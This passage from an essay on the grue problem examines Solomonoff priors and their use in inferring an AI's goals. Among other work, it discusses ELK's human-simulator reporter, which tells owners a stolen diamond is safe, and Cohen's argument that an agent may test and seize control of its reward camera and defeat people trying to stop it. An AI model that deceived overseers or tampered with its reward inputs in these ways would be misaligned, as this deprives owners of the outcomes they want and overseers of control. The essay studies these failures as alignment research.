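R looks rigged because it needs only one bit to imitate U, while U needs about 50 bits to imitate R, since it has to spell out the grue collector. But U and W can each imitate the other by adding a reversal after gem 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits either way. The two translations total 40 bits, and switching from U to W shifts the gap by exactly that much, from 20 bits in favour of green to 20 bits in favour of grue. Someone who had grown up with W would say that U was the machine with the added reversal, just as Goodman's speaker finds a date hidden in "green".

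Keeping U but changing how we record the data would have the same effect. Neth points out that predictions from a Solomonoff prior also depend on how we encode a real problem as zeros and ones. An observer could, for example, write 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. In *Law without law*, Müller proves that any computable, reversible relabelling that keeps the bits in order maps the set of all Solomonoff priors to itself. So for every such prior that favours green, there is another that favours grue just as strongly.

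### Waiting for the priors to converge

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually reply that the choice of language doesn't matter in the long run. Any two of these priors stay within a constant factor of each other on every string, so they assign zero probability to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that observers whose priors are related in this way, and who see the same data, will almost surely end up with nearly the same probabilities for all future data.

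For the collector, this can happen quickly. Suppose one observer measures simplicity on U and another on W, and both think the collector follows its goal 95% of the time. The first million gems do not bring them closer to agreement. After that, each green gem the collector takes is 19 times as probable under the green goal as under the grue one. Five such gems multiply the odds in favour of green by about 2.5 million, which outweighs the W observer's initial odds of a million to one against it. After ten, even that observer favours green by nearly six million to one.

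Sterkenburg's (2026) *Solomonoff Induction* gives a version of this guarantee that holds for every sequence. A forecaster's total loss is the sum, over all steps, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a forecaster mixes many hypotheses, its total loss exceeds that of any one of them by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. If the collector wants green gems, using W instead of U therefore raises this limit by only about 20 bits, however long the sequence.

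A 20-bit penalty is very small when spread over millions of forecasts, but with tied goals all of it falls on the first few cases after the switch. Someone forecasting gems can tolerate five bad predictions in a row, whereas the diamond's owner may lose the diamond the first time the outcome goal and the reading goal diverge.

Sterkenburg also points out that it matters whether we choose the machine before or after we have the data. If we choose two machines first and then let the data grow, the complexities per bit that they assign will converge, but if we choose the machine after seeing the data, the difference in complexity can be any size. An observer choosing between tied goals is in the second position, because the record already exists and adding more of the same won't help.

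More observation cannot break a complete tie, such as the one between the collector who loves green gems and the incompetent collector who hates them. The convergence theorem is about predictions, so two observers may agree about every future move and still disagree forever, by a million to one, about what the collector wants.

An agent's own behaviour can keep a tie between hypotheses from breaking. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that has a Solomonoff-style prior over environments and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a prior that gives almost all its weight to the hypothesis that the world will behave normally while the agent follows the policy but will never reward it again if it deviates. While the agent obeys, it sees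 what it would see in a normal world, so the hypothesis never loses weight. The agent deviates only if it expects almost no reward from obeying.

Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic* prior. In a task that rewards correct guesses about the next bit, it can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than chance. The machine that defines the prior need not be very unusual. If the agent abandons that policy only when its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum, the machine can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of 10 bits. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, which may also be short.

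The remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploration can break an untested tie, but Leike and Hutter warn that one agent guaranteed to do well in the long run on average, whatever the machine, has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

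### The search for a natural machine

If the data can't settle the choice between U and W in time, some property of the machines themselves might. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* is the most ambitious attempt to find such a property. It starts from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to imitate. For instance, a computer with a random million-bit string built in can easily imitate ordinary computers, but they can't easily imitate it.

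Müller turns this into a random walk among universal computers. The walk starts at any one of them and gives it a random bit. After reading that bit, the computer treats the rest of its input as some other computer would. If that other computer is also universal, the walk can move there and repeat the process. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares would measure how natural each one was. Averaging the probabilities that all the computers assign to a string, weighted by these shares, would then give the string a probability that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

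But there are no stable shares. Müller constructs an endless chain of computers, which he compares to a computer virus. Each computer leads to a slightly modified copy of itself, with a probability that rises along the chain from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and so on. A walk that enters at the start has at least a 28% chance of never leaving the chain.

Stable shares do exist for some smaller sets of computers, where the method can count against machines with odd strings built in, but not against W. Relabelling the outputs of every computer in such a set, for example by reversing everything after the millionth bit, produces another set with equally stable shares. If the original set already contains the relabelled version of each computer, the two versions have the same share. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this problem. Even a physicist measuring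 the complexity of a box of gas must first decide how to write its state as a string, for example whether to list the positions or the velocities first.

Leike and Hutter consider a more modest rule, which would accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program. They note that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. W would probably pass anyway, since each imitation would take 20 bits. Leike and Hutter think the machines behind their own bad priors should count as unnatural, but they have no definition of "natural" that would exclude those machines.

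Some writers still hold that certain languages are better than others. Rathmanner and Hutter explored whether some universal machines might be more natural but, according to Neth, reached no conclusion. Neth also notes that Aron Vallinder, in a 2012 master's thesis, suggests that the hypothesis "all emeralds are green" might deserve a higher prior because it is simpler. Neth replies that it is simpler on a "natural" machine but not on a "gruesome" one, so the argument needs a reason to prefer the natural machine.

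A defender might only need agreement on a class of acceptable machines, such as the programming languages people actually use, rather than a single best one, and could then try to show that green is simpler in all of them. This seems likely, since in any familiar language a switch at gem 1,000,000 needs an extra clause. The gap criterion can't prove this, because a translator between two real languages usually takes far more than 20 bits, so somebody would have to compare the programs directly. It is also unclear what agreement among these languages would mean, since people designed them all for human purposes, which the collector may not share.

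Scorzato's argument about measurement would give the defender a reason to treat W's reversing device as an addition, since a physical grue detector needs extra parts. But that reason comes from physics, not from the theory of computation. It also fits a different project, that of measuring simplicity on whatever physical system does the learning, such as a neural network, instead of searching for a machine that is right for everyone.

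### Convergence or computability

Another difficulty for the convergence reply is that nobody can compute a Solomonoff prior. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string means ruling out every shorter program, and no algorithm can always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print the string or run forever without doing so. The usual answer is to approximate, for instance by stopping the search after a fixed time and using the shortest program found so far.

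Neth argues that anyone who gives this answer cannot also give the other. The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, there is a sequence that starts with 0 and in which each later bit is the opposite of the one the prior makes more probable. A computer can therefore calculate the sequence too. Yet the prior gives each bit after the first a probability of at most one half, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

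For example, if the prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and we write 0 whenever the chances are equal, the sequence that defeats it is an endless run of 0s. Many other computable priors would learn that sequence, but they would fail on different ones.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires that neither observer rule out anything the other allows, and two computable approximations may fail to meet this condition. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that, in such cases, at least one observer must allow some chance that more shared evidence will drive the two towards complete disagreement. If one approximation started from a natural machine and the other from a gruesome one, the difference between them might never disappear. We could require both approximations to rule out the same patterns, but then we would be excluding some computable patterns in advance,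 which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

So a defender must choose between guaranteed convergence and a prior that someone can use. The defender could reply that the uncomputable prior is the observer's real opinion and that the approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold such an opinion, since whatever the agent represents and acts on is presumably computable.

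The dilemma is less serious than it sounds for our collector, because any computable prior that gives some weight to both the green goal and the grue goal will lead to the right one soon after gem 1,000,000. Neth's argument undermines only the general assurance that the choice of machine will stop mattering whatever the hypotheses are.

Sterkenburg draws the stronger conclusion that there is no universal prediction method, although one could say that Solomonoff's approach comes close to being one. Putnam had asked for a method that detects every computable pattern and is itself computable, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements. Solomonoff's approach weakens the second requirement. A computer can produce ever better estimates of M(x) from below, but no one knows how good they are at a given stage. A prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so its estimates can get worse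 before they get better.

### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

The Solomonoff prior favours short programs and provably learns every computable pattern. Together, these facts look like a mathematical defence of Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg questions whether the prior learns because it favours short programs. The proof that it learns relies on *dominance*, which means that for each hypothesis in the class, the prior gives any data at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives them. A prior has this property as long as it gives every hypothesis a weight above zero, even if simple hypotheses get no more weight than complex ones.

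The same family of priors can also be defined without coin tosses or program lengths, by a theorem that Sterkenburg describes. One lists all the hypotheses and gives them any computable weights, as long as none is zero and they add up to no more than 1. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing weights. An observer could decide to favour grue by a million to one, and some universal machine would have a Solomonoff prior with that preference.

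The choice of language matters more for ties than for ordinary prediction. Dominance ensures that the green goal and the grue goal both get some prior probability, which is enough for a forecaster if the evidence will eventually separate them. But it doesn't limit the ratio between those probabilities, and that ratio is all the observer wants to know when the goals are tied.

Lang tries to give the preference for simplicity a firmer basis. The usual prior is based only on the shortest program for each hypothesis, which Lang finds somewhat arbitrary. Lang instead weights a hypothesis by the chance that random code produces it, counting all of its programs. A hypothesis can then get a high weight from one short program or from a huge number of longer ones, which it might have if many choices of coordinates described the same universe.

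The change makes the prior easier to motivate but more dependent on the choice of machine. With the usual weights, switching machines changes the weight of every hypothesis by at most a constant factor. Lang reports an argument by Cole Wyeth that the new weights have no such limit, so even for a single pair of machines, there is no fixed limit on how much switching can change the relative weight of two hypotheses. Lang also concedes that the universal machine "feels unnatural".

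Lang guesses that whether we should try to predict the real world in this way depends on how much we have observed. Approximating Solomonoff's method may become increasingly useful over long periods, but over short ones Lang would put more trust in the priors that evolution has given us. When goals are tied, the observations that could distinguish them stay few however long we watch, so an observer following Lang's advice would fall back on the inborn sense of similarity that Quine described.

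## Is the outcome simpler than the sensor reading?

The collector's two goals differ by one clause about a date. The vault system's goals are about different kinds of thing, a stone and a signal, so their lengths can depend far more on the choice of language.

### The same goals in two languages

The bit counts below are invented. Suppose the vault system receives 1,024 input signals. One of them, signal 417, comes from recognition software in the camera, which sends a 1 whenever the picture looks like the diamond. In a language whose basic terms are the input signals, the reading goal is "keep signal 417 at 1", and picking one signal out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The outcome goal can't be specified by picking a signal, because none of the signals is the diamond. A program for it has to define solid objects, positions, light and lenses in terms of patterns in the signals, and then use those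 definitions to work out where the diamond is. Suppose that takes 10,000 bits.

In another language, the basic terms are the variables of a world model the system has already learned. If the model has about a million variables (2^20), and both the diamond's location and the camera's signal are among them, each takes 20 bits to pick out, so neither goal is simpler.

An efficient code gives shorter names to the variables that come up more often. The diamond's location helps to predict the camera's signal, the scales under the pedestal and the behaviour of thieves, so it might account for one reference in 1,024. Its name would then take 10 bits. If the camera's signal accounts for one reference in 32,768, its name takes 15 bits.

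| Basic terms | Reading goal | Outcome goal | Starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input signals | 10 bits | 10,000 bits | 2^9,990 to 1 for the reading goal |
| World-model variables, equal names | 20 bits | 20 bits | Even |
| World-model variables, short names for common ones | 15 bits | 10 bits | 32 to 1 for the outcome goal |

The invariance theorem allows a difference this large because a translator between the first language and the others has to contain the theory of the world.

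The large lead in the first row is misleading for a capable system. To keep the camera showing the diamond for years, the system has to predict burglaries, power cuts and the effects of its own machinery, so it needs the world model whichever goal it has. If we count the bits for the whole agent, the 10,000 bits for the world model appear on both sides and cancel. The lead is real only for something like a thermostat, which reacts to a signal without modelling where it comes from. For a system that plans, the difference may be only a few bits, and which goal they favour depends on how the system happens to store information.

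### Wanting something nobody observes

Most human goals are hard to state in terms of observations. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, while knowing that they will never find out. No description of what this person will see or hear captures that hope. The friend's happiness is a *latent variable*, a quantity that is part of a model but that nobody observes directly. Diamonds and trees are latent variables too, since our eyes receive only light and our brains infer the objects from it.

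In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. If X stands for latent variables, the agent must estimate them with its world model. But u depends on X itself, not on the estimate. For example, if a diamond is gone but a recording fools its owner into believing it is still there, the owner's estimate of utility is high while the actual utility is low.

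That raises the question of what a latent variable in one agent's model corresponds to in the world, or in another agent's model. AI safety researchers call this the *pointers problem*. Some variables correspond to nothing. A person might care about the happiness of ghosts, but a machine couldn't make ghosts happy because they don't exist. Other variables become hard to find in a better model. A medieval doctor wanted to balance a patient's humours, but a modern medical AI has no variable for humours. If the AI adopted the doctor's model to make sense of this goal, it would also make the doctor's mistakes.

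A 20-bit pointer can therefore specify the goal only in a model that already has the right variable. The owner's word "diamond" belongs to the owner's model, so giving the machine the owner's goal requires a translation between the two models, which adds to the bit count.

### Two ways to answer a question

Christiano and colleagues try to obtain such a translation by training. One part of the vault system, the *predictor*, forecasts the footage. They add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer. If the system later chooses its plans by the reporter's answers, it will pursue either the outcome or something close to the reading, depending on the kind of reporter that training produced.

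To compare possible reporters, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate probabilities for the rest. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The human might have a single node for the diamond, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

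The *direct translator* computes the human's nodes from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and checks which value of the human's nodes fits that position. If the predictor predicts that a thief will take the diamond and leave a convincing picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone.

The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It applies the human's process of inference to them and reports what a person watching would believe. When the footage is accurate, or the tampering is obvious, the two reporters give the same answers.

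The simulator looks like the longer program. It has to contain both the human's entire net, including how all the concepts relate to one another, and a method of inference. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's nodes. If the reporter has to answer just one question, the translator needs only a few definitions, while the simulator still needs most of the human's net. So a *complexity penalty*, an extra term in training that counts against more complex reporters, should favour the translator and therefore the outcome goal.

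### A bigger predictor

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample keeps the human the same and enlarges the predictor. The simulator's length depends on the human's net, so it stays the same, but the translator may grow. Defining how many people are in a room is fairly easy when the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies. If it represents molecules, the definition also has to specify how molecules make up bodies, and atoms and fields would add further layers.

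Suppose the simulator takes 50,000 bits, and the translator takes 5,000 for a predictor that uses rigid bodies, plus 20,000 for each layer below that. The translator then takes 25,000 bits for molecules and 45,000 for atoms, so it is still the shorter program. For fields it takes 65,000, so the penalty selects the simulator instead.

Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic and that the layers could not go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches between a machine's concepts and ours could have the same effect, and that translation may be complicated even for existing neural networks.

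A translator should need to be no longer than a copy of the predictor plus whatever it takes to express the result in human terms. But this limit rises with the size of the predictor, unlike the simulator's length. The limit also applies only to facts that the predictor represents explicitly. A predictor might store the positions of the diamond and the walls without ever calculating whether the diamond is inside the walls, and some questions would need far longer calculations than that.

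The human's model may also be unusually easy to describe. People build their picture of the world partly by looking for simple accounts that predict well, so a search for short programs is a good way to find it. There is no similar reason to expect the translation to be short. If one library shelves its books by author and another by subject, both systems can be simple, yet there may be no short rule for converting one set of shelf numbers into the other.

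### Charging for time

Favouring faster reporters may work better than favouring shorter ones, which can select the wrong reporter. The simulator has to reconstruct a person's beliefs from the footage for every question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed.

A large predictor may also slow the translator down, since looking something up among 10^13 nodes may mean reading a great many of them. But the simulator's running time, unlike its length, isn't fixed. Puzzling footage takes more work to interpret, and the translator avoids that work by reusing the predictor's results. The amount of work avoided may grow with the size of the predictor.

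The penalty works only if the training cases are hard enough for this saving to matter. Christiano and colleagues give the extreme example of an encrypted message, which would take the simulator far too long to decipher. But the predictor can't decipher it either, so the translator gains nothing. The trainers need scenes that are hard to interpret from the footage, easy for the predictor, and still clear enough for people to label correctly. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone could assemble such a set, and they consider this penalty more promising than the one on complexity.

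One refinement is to penalise reliance on late stages of the predictor's calculation. Say a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The predictor calculates the theft first and the rip afterwards. The translator can answer once the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator also needs the later steps, which determine whether a viewer would notice anything. The penalty should therefore favour the translator.

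It fails with a more careful robber, who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is rigged, the viewer is sure to see nothing wrong, but a theft may or may not follow. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will believe it is safe can therefore finish earlier than an honest one, and it will report that the diamond is safe.

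### Continuity and compression

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better methods and received 197 proposals. One was to prefer reporters whose answers change smoothly. For example, in a series of ten robberies, a false screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator would report a theft in the first nine robberies and then suddenly report that all is well in the tenth, while the translator would report a theft in all ten.

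To penalise the sudden change, the trainers need a way to tell that the ninth and tenth robberies are nearly alike. They could compare the predictor's internal states, but this fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning. The translator's answers would then change suddenly between similar states, so the penalty would fall on the translator. Gärdenfors's account of green had the same weakness, since whether a region is convex depends on the axes.

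Another proposal applies simplicity to the predictor's state instead of the reporter. A second AI compresses the state as far as possible while keeping enough to answer people's questions, in the hope that the summary will keep the facts rather than the footage. The centre objects that the shortest summary may come from imitating a human. Storing anything the human has no concept for wastes space, so the most efficient code starts from the human's beliefs and repeats their errors. The centre was unsure whether any program could do this fast enough, and thought the proposal does make things harder for a dishonest reporter.

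These counterexamples come from an unusually strict test. Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game in which one player proposes a method and the other tries to describe a conceivable situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Simplicity and speed therefore don't favour the outcome in every possible case, but they might still favour it in most networks that people actually train.

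### When a rule ignores the predictor

Some later work on the problem replaces the search for individual counterexamples with a general argument. On this view, training rules out every reporter that gets a labelled case wrong, then uses a ranking of reporters to pick one of those that remain. Penalizing a reporter's length or running time is one way to rank them.

Suppose that in one predictor, node 38 records whether the diamond is in the vault, and node 187 records whether the footage will show it there. A second predictor is identical except that the two nodes have swapped numbers. The candidate reporters, "read node 38" and "read node 187", are equally long and equally fast, and they agree on every labelled case because the footage is accurate in those cases. A ranking based only on the reporters has to put the same one first for both predictors. If that is "read node 38", the first predictor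 gets an honest reporter and the second gets one that reports what the footage will show.

Swapping the node numbers has the same effect as replacing green and blue with grue and bleen. The reporter's text doesn't specify which numbering applies, so no preference among texts can be right under both numberings.

One reader objected that a translator moved to a different predictor should produce nonsense, not a description of the footage. That is probably true of two predictors chosen at random, but a worst-case argument needs only one pair where the moved translator does describe the footage. Limiting the translator's length makes the search easier because it leaves a finite number of candidates, but it doesn't help with the swap, where both candidates are already short.

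A rule that examines the predictor can escape the argument. In the example, it could distinguish the two nodes by which comes earlier in the calculation, as the penalty for late stages does. Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator produces nonsense if attached to the wrong predictor, whereas a simulator needs only the footage and works with almost any predictor. But a simulator could avoid this penalty by including a description of its own predictor and answering at random when attached to any other. The description would make the simulator longer, though not by much if the predictor consists of a few physical laws applied to a vast number of atoms.

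The Alignment Research Center has since tried to explain particular correlations in a model's output from the model's internal structure. Its test case is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, where the aim is to identify small moving patterns called gliders.

### The agent runs the test itself

In all these proposals, people choose how to train the reporter. Cohen and colleagues' argument about reward signals concerns an agent that must learn for itself what its rewards are about.

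In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is. A camera films the number, and software passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can form two models of where its reward comes from. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera records. An agent sure of the distal model will try to improve the world, while one sure of the proximal model will try to control the camera.

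The two models fit every reward equally well until the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment could refute the other model in favour of the distal one, because the box affects the reward only through the camera. More evidence therefore makes things worse for the designer. A prior that favours the outcome helps only if it is strong enough to stop the agent from running the test.

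The third of the six assumptions in Cohen's argument is only that the agent does not initially find the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one, so the two need not start out equally probable. We can estimate how large a lead the distal model would need to prevent the test. Suppose the agent gives up one unit of reward to run the test. If the proximal model is right, controlling the camera will bring in an extra 0.1 units per step for a million steps, or 100,000 units in all. The test is then worth running if the proximal model has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. To prevent it, the distal model needs a lead of about 17 bits, far more than the 5 bits in the earlier table. The required lead grows by one bit each time the agent's planning horizon doubles.

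In some settings, the outcome may be simpler by a large enough margin. Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than a model of planet Earth with a computer on it that simulates a chess game and sends out rewards. But an agent that needs to understand computers and cameras for its work already has most of that model, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. The world model's complexity cancels, as it did in the bit count, but here that removes the outcome's lead.

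Designers could try to restore the distal model's simplicity advantage artificially. Cohen discusses occasionally interfering with the camera while pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". The proximal model then needs an extra clause about the button, while the distal model stays the same. More such tricks might make the proximal model arbitrarily complicated, and Cohen wants someone to study whether that is reasonable.

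*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that works in episodes inside a room. The design penalises world models for the memory they use during an episode, instead of for their program length. Modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone, so a strong enough penalty is meant to make the agent dismiss models that give it a reason to interfere outside. This would be hard to adapt to the vault, because thieves come from outside and the system has to predict them.

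The other five assumptions can fail too. They are that the agent forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people do, plans rationally under uncertainty, can run tests that sacrifice little reward, has some way to seize control of its reward, and can defeat the people who try to stop it. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards has little to gain from experimenting. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the assumption about rational planning.

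The interviewer, drawing on Alex Turner and others, raises the more basic objection that trained agents may not aim at reward at all. A breeder who keeps the best dog from each litter doesn't give the dogs any desire to be selected. Training could likewise produce an agent that performs its task without representing the reward. Cohen answers that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can tamper with whatever it treats as evidence. For a narrow task, Cohen regards "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes from winning" as two descriptions of the same agent. Under either description, the agent needs a very strong inductive bias towards winning.

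Cohen's reply is convincing for agents that keep learning what their goal is while they work. It is less convincing for an agent whose goal is fixed before deployment, because that agent has no uncertainty about its reward to resolve.

### Modelling what the owner believed

All these methods rank the tied goals by some kind of penalty. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead ask what people believed when they gave their feedback. If an owner praised the system because they thought the diamond was safe, the praise should count as evidence for the goal of keeping the diamond safe, even if the diamond was already gone.

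In their theory, a person values a course of events by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes it. Let R be the list of likings, λ the features that are really present and ε the features that the person believes are present after seeing the evidence. Then

true value = λ · R, and feedback = ε · R,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

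The vault example has two features, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows it". The outcome goal is R = (1, 0) and the reading goal is R = (0, 1). An owner who always trusts the camera believes (1, 1) when the diamond appears on it and (0, 0) when it doesn't. Both goals predict feedback of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so they are tied. If the owner sees somebody slide a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the owner believes (0, 1). The outcome goal then predicts feedback of 0 and the reading goal predicts 1, so a single case breaks the tie. The result also applies to tampering that the owner would never detect, because R stays the same.

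In general, two lists of likings are indistinguishable if they lead to the same feedback for every belief the person forms. Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs *complete* when any two indistinguishable lists also assign the same true value to everything that can happen. A model is complete, for example, if the person's beliefs cover enough different combinations of features, as they do once the owner has seen the photograph.

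The human simulator brings the tie back if we add a third feature, "the owner is satisfied that the diamond is safe". The owner's beliefs in the three cases are then (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the first and third entries always match. Caring about the diamond, (1, 0, 0), and caring about the owner's satisfaction, (0, 0, 1), therefore predict the same feedback. More footage is unlikely to help, because an owner who believes the diamond is gone can hardly be satisfied that it is safe. Asking the owner to rate an imaginary theft that fools everyone would separate the two goals, and Lang and Forré's framework can accommodate hypothetical cases like this.

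Even then, the system has to recognise such a theft when it really happens. The theory takes λ as known, so it assumes that somebody has already worked out which real events count as the diamond being in the vault, which is the direct translator's job. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's features exactly. They suggest using a richer set, drawn from the internal representations of large AI models, from which a linear map could recover the person's features. Their proposal therefore depends on whether those representations contain something close enough to the owner's idea of a diamond for such a map to exist.

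## If a language is agreed, is the simplest goal the right one?

Suppose everybody agrees to measure length in an ordinary programming language, in which green is simpler than grue. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest account of an agent may still attribute the wrong goal to it. Their argument concerns complete ties, in which each rival goal is paired with its own planner. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's *policy*, meaning what it would do in every situation, so there are no experiments left to run.

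### Five readings of one collector

Suppose a collector faces only three situations. It takes green gems in daylight, leaves blue gems in daylight and leaves green gems at dusk. Most people would say it wants green gems but can't see colours in poor light. On this reading, the reward is 1 for taking a green gem and −1 for taking a blue one. The planner picks the action with the higher reward, except that at dusk it treats every gem as blue.

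Behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer this reading to any other. A planner could ignore the reward it is given and always produce the collector's policy. It would produce the same three moves whether the reward was for green gems or for gravel. The same construction works for any policy, which proves that for every reward and every policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the policy perfectly and explain nothing:

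- An indifferent planner, which always produces this policy, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward multiplied by −1.

| Situation | Move | Sensible reward (take / leave) | Greedy pair's reward (take / leave) | Anti-greedy pair's reward (take / leave) |
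|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green gem, daylight | take | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Blue gem, daylight | leave | −1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |
| Green gem, dusk | leave | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |

The fifth reading reverses both signs in the sensible one. The collector's reward is negative for green gems and positive for blue ones, and its planner picks the action with the lower reward and makes the same mistake at dusk.

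A helper trying to serve the collector would act differently on each reading. On the sensible reading, it would bring a lamp at dusk. On the greedy one, it would leave green gems alone at dusk, because the collector supposedly wants exactly what it already does. On the sign-reversed one, it would fill the bag with blue gems. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward that fits the collector's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

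### Why the wrong readings are short

Let π be the policy, and let (p, R) be any planner and reward that produce it. Running p on R gives π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy once we add a short instruction to run the one on the other. In the other direction, a program for the policy becomes the indifferent pair once we add "ignore the reward, which is 0". If the two additions take b and a bits, then

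K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + a ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

The indifferent pair is therefore at most a + b bits longer than the shortest pair. The greedy pair needs a slightly longer addition, "give 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, then pick the highest". The anti-greedy pair needs the same addition with the signs changed.

In an invented example, a realistic collector's policy takes 1,000 bits, and a and b are 10 bits each. Every pair then takes at least 990 bits, and the indifferent pair takes at most 1,010. If the sensible pair takes 1,200 bits, a simplicity prior favours the indifferent pair by at least 2^190 to 1. If the sensible pair takes 990, the prior may favour it by up to 20 bits, or about a million to one. So the argument against Occam's razor depends on the length of the sensible pair, which the inequality doesn't determine.

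### What is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs exist. They also prove that, in any language where the constructions take at most some number of bits c, these pairs are among the shortest and the sign-reversed pair is about as long as the original. They leave it to intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable, so they call the versions about "reasonable" languages semi-formal. They admit that the conclusion fails in a language rigged to give the sensible pair a one-character name.

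The claim that the sensible pair is *longer* than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 NeurIPS submission objected that it assumed this without justification and set no limit on the constants involved. After the authors replied, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

Their case for the conjecture starts from human irrationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people has to specify how strong this bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which behaviour counts as a mistake. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier judgements.

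This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but so is the policy. If a person's brain really works by wanting things and planning clumsily for them, the shortest program for that person's behaviour may contain the sensible pair. The degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would then be slightly longer. Physics has degenerate theories too, such as an empty beginning of the universe followed by a "law" that lists every event, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless to physicists.

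A defender of the conjecture can answer that the sensible pair specifies how far the collector falls short of its goal in each situation, whereas in the degenerate pairs the shortfall is the same everywhere, either zero or total. Unless a short calculation recovers the varying shortfalls from the policy, the sensible pair needs extra bits to store them. Nobody has found such a calculation, but nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either, so I would not treat the failure as strong evidence that no such calculation exists.

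The sign-reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. "Pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest", and a hatred of green gems takes no longer to state than a love of them. Any difference in length between a goal and its reverse comes from small details of the language.

Other penalties work little better. Penalising running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, and penalising only the planner's favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex might still allow a reading that is indifferent in half the situations and greedy in the rest.

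### Assuming some rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* that observation cannot supply. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish.

Software that infers goals makes such assumptions openly. As *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) explains, one standard method assumes that agents are rational and treats a nearly optimal plan for a goal as evidence of that goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) combines a prior over a list of goals with a score r for how efficiently the actions serve each one. In one common form,

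P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × e^(r/τ),

where a larger τ means that the agent's choices are noisier. A collector that hated green gems would be serving its goal very inefficiently by taking them, so the sign-reversed reading gets almost no probability. The greedy reading drops out only because nobody puts "doing exactly what I do" on the list.

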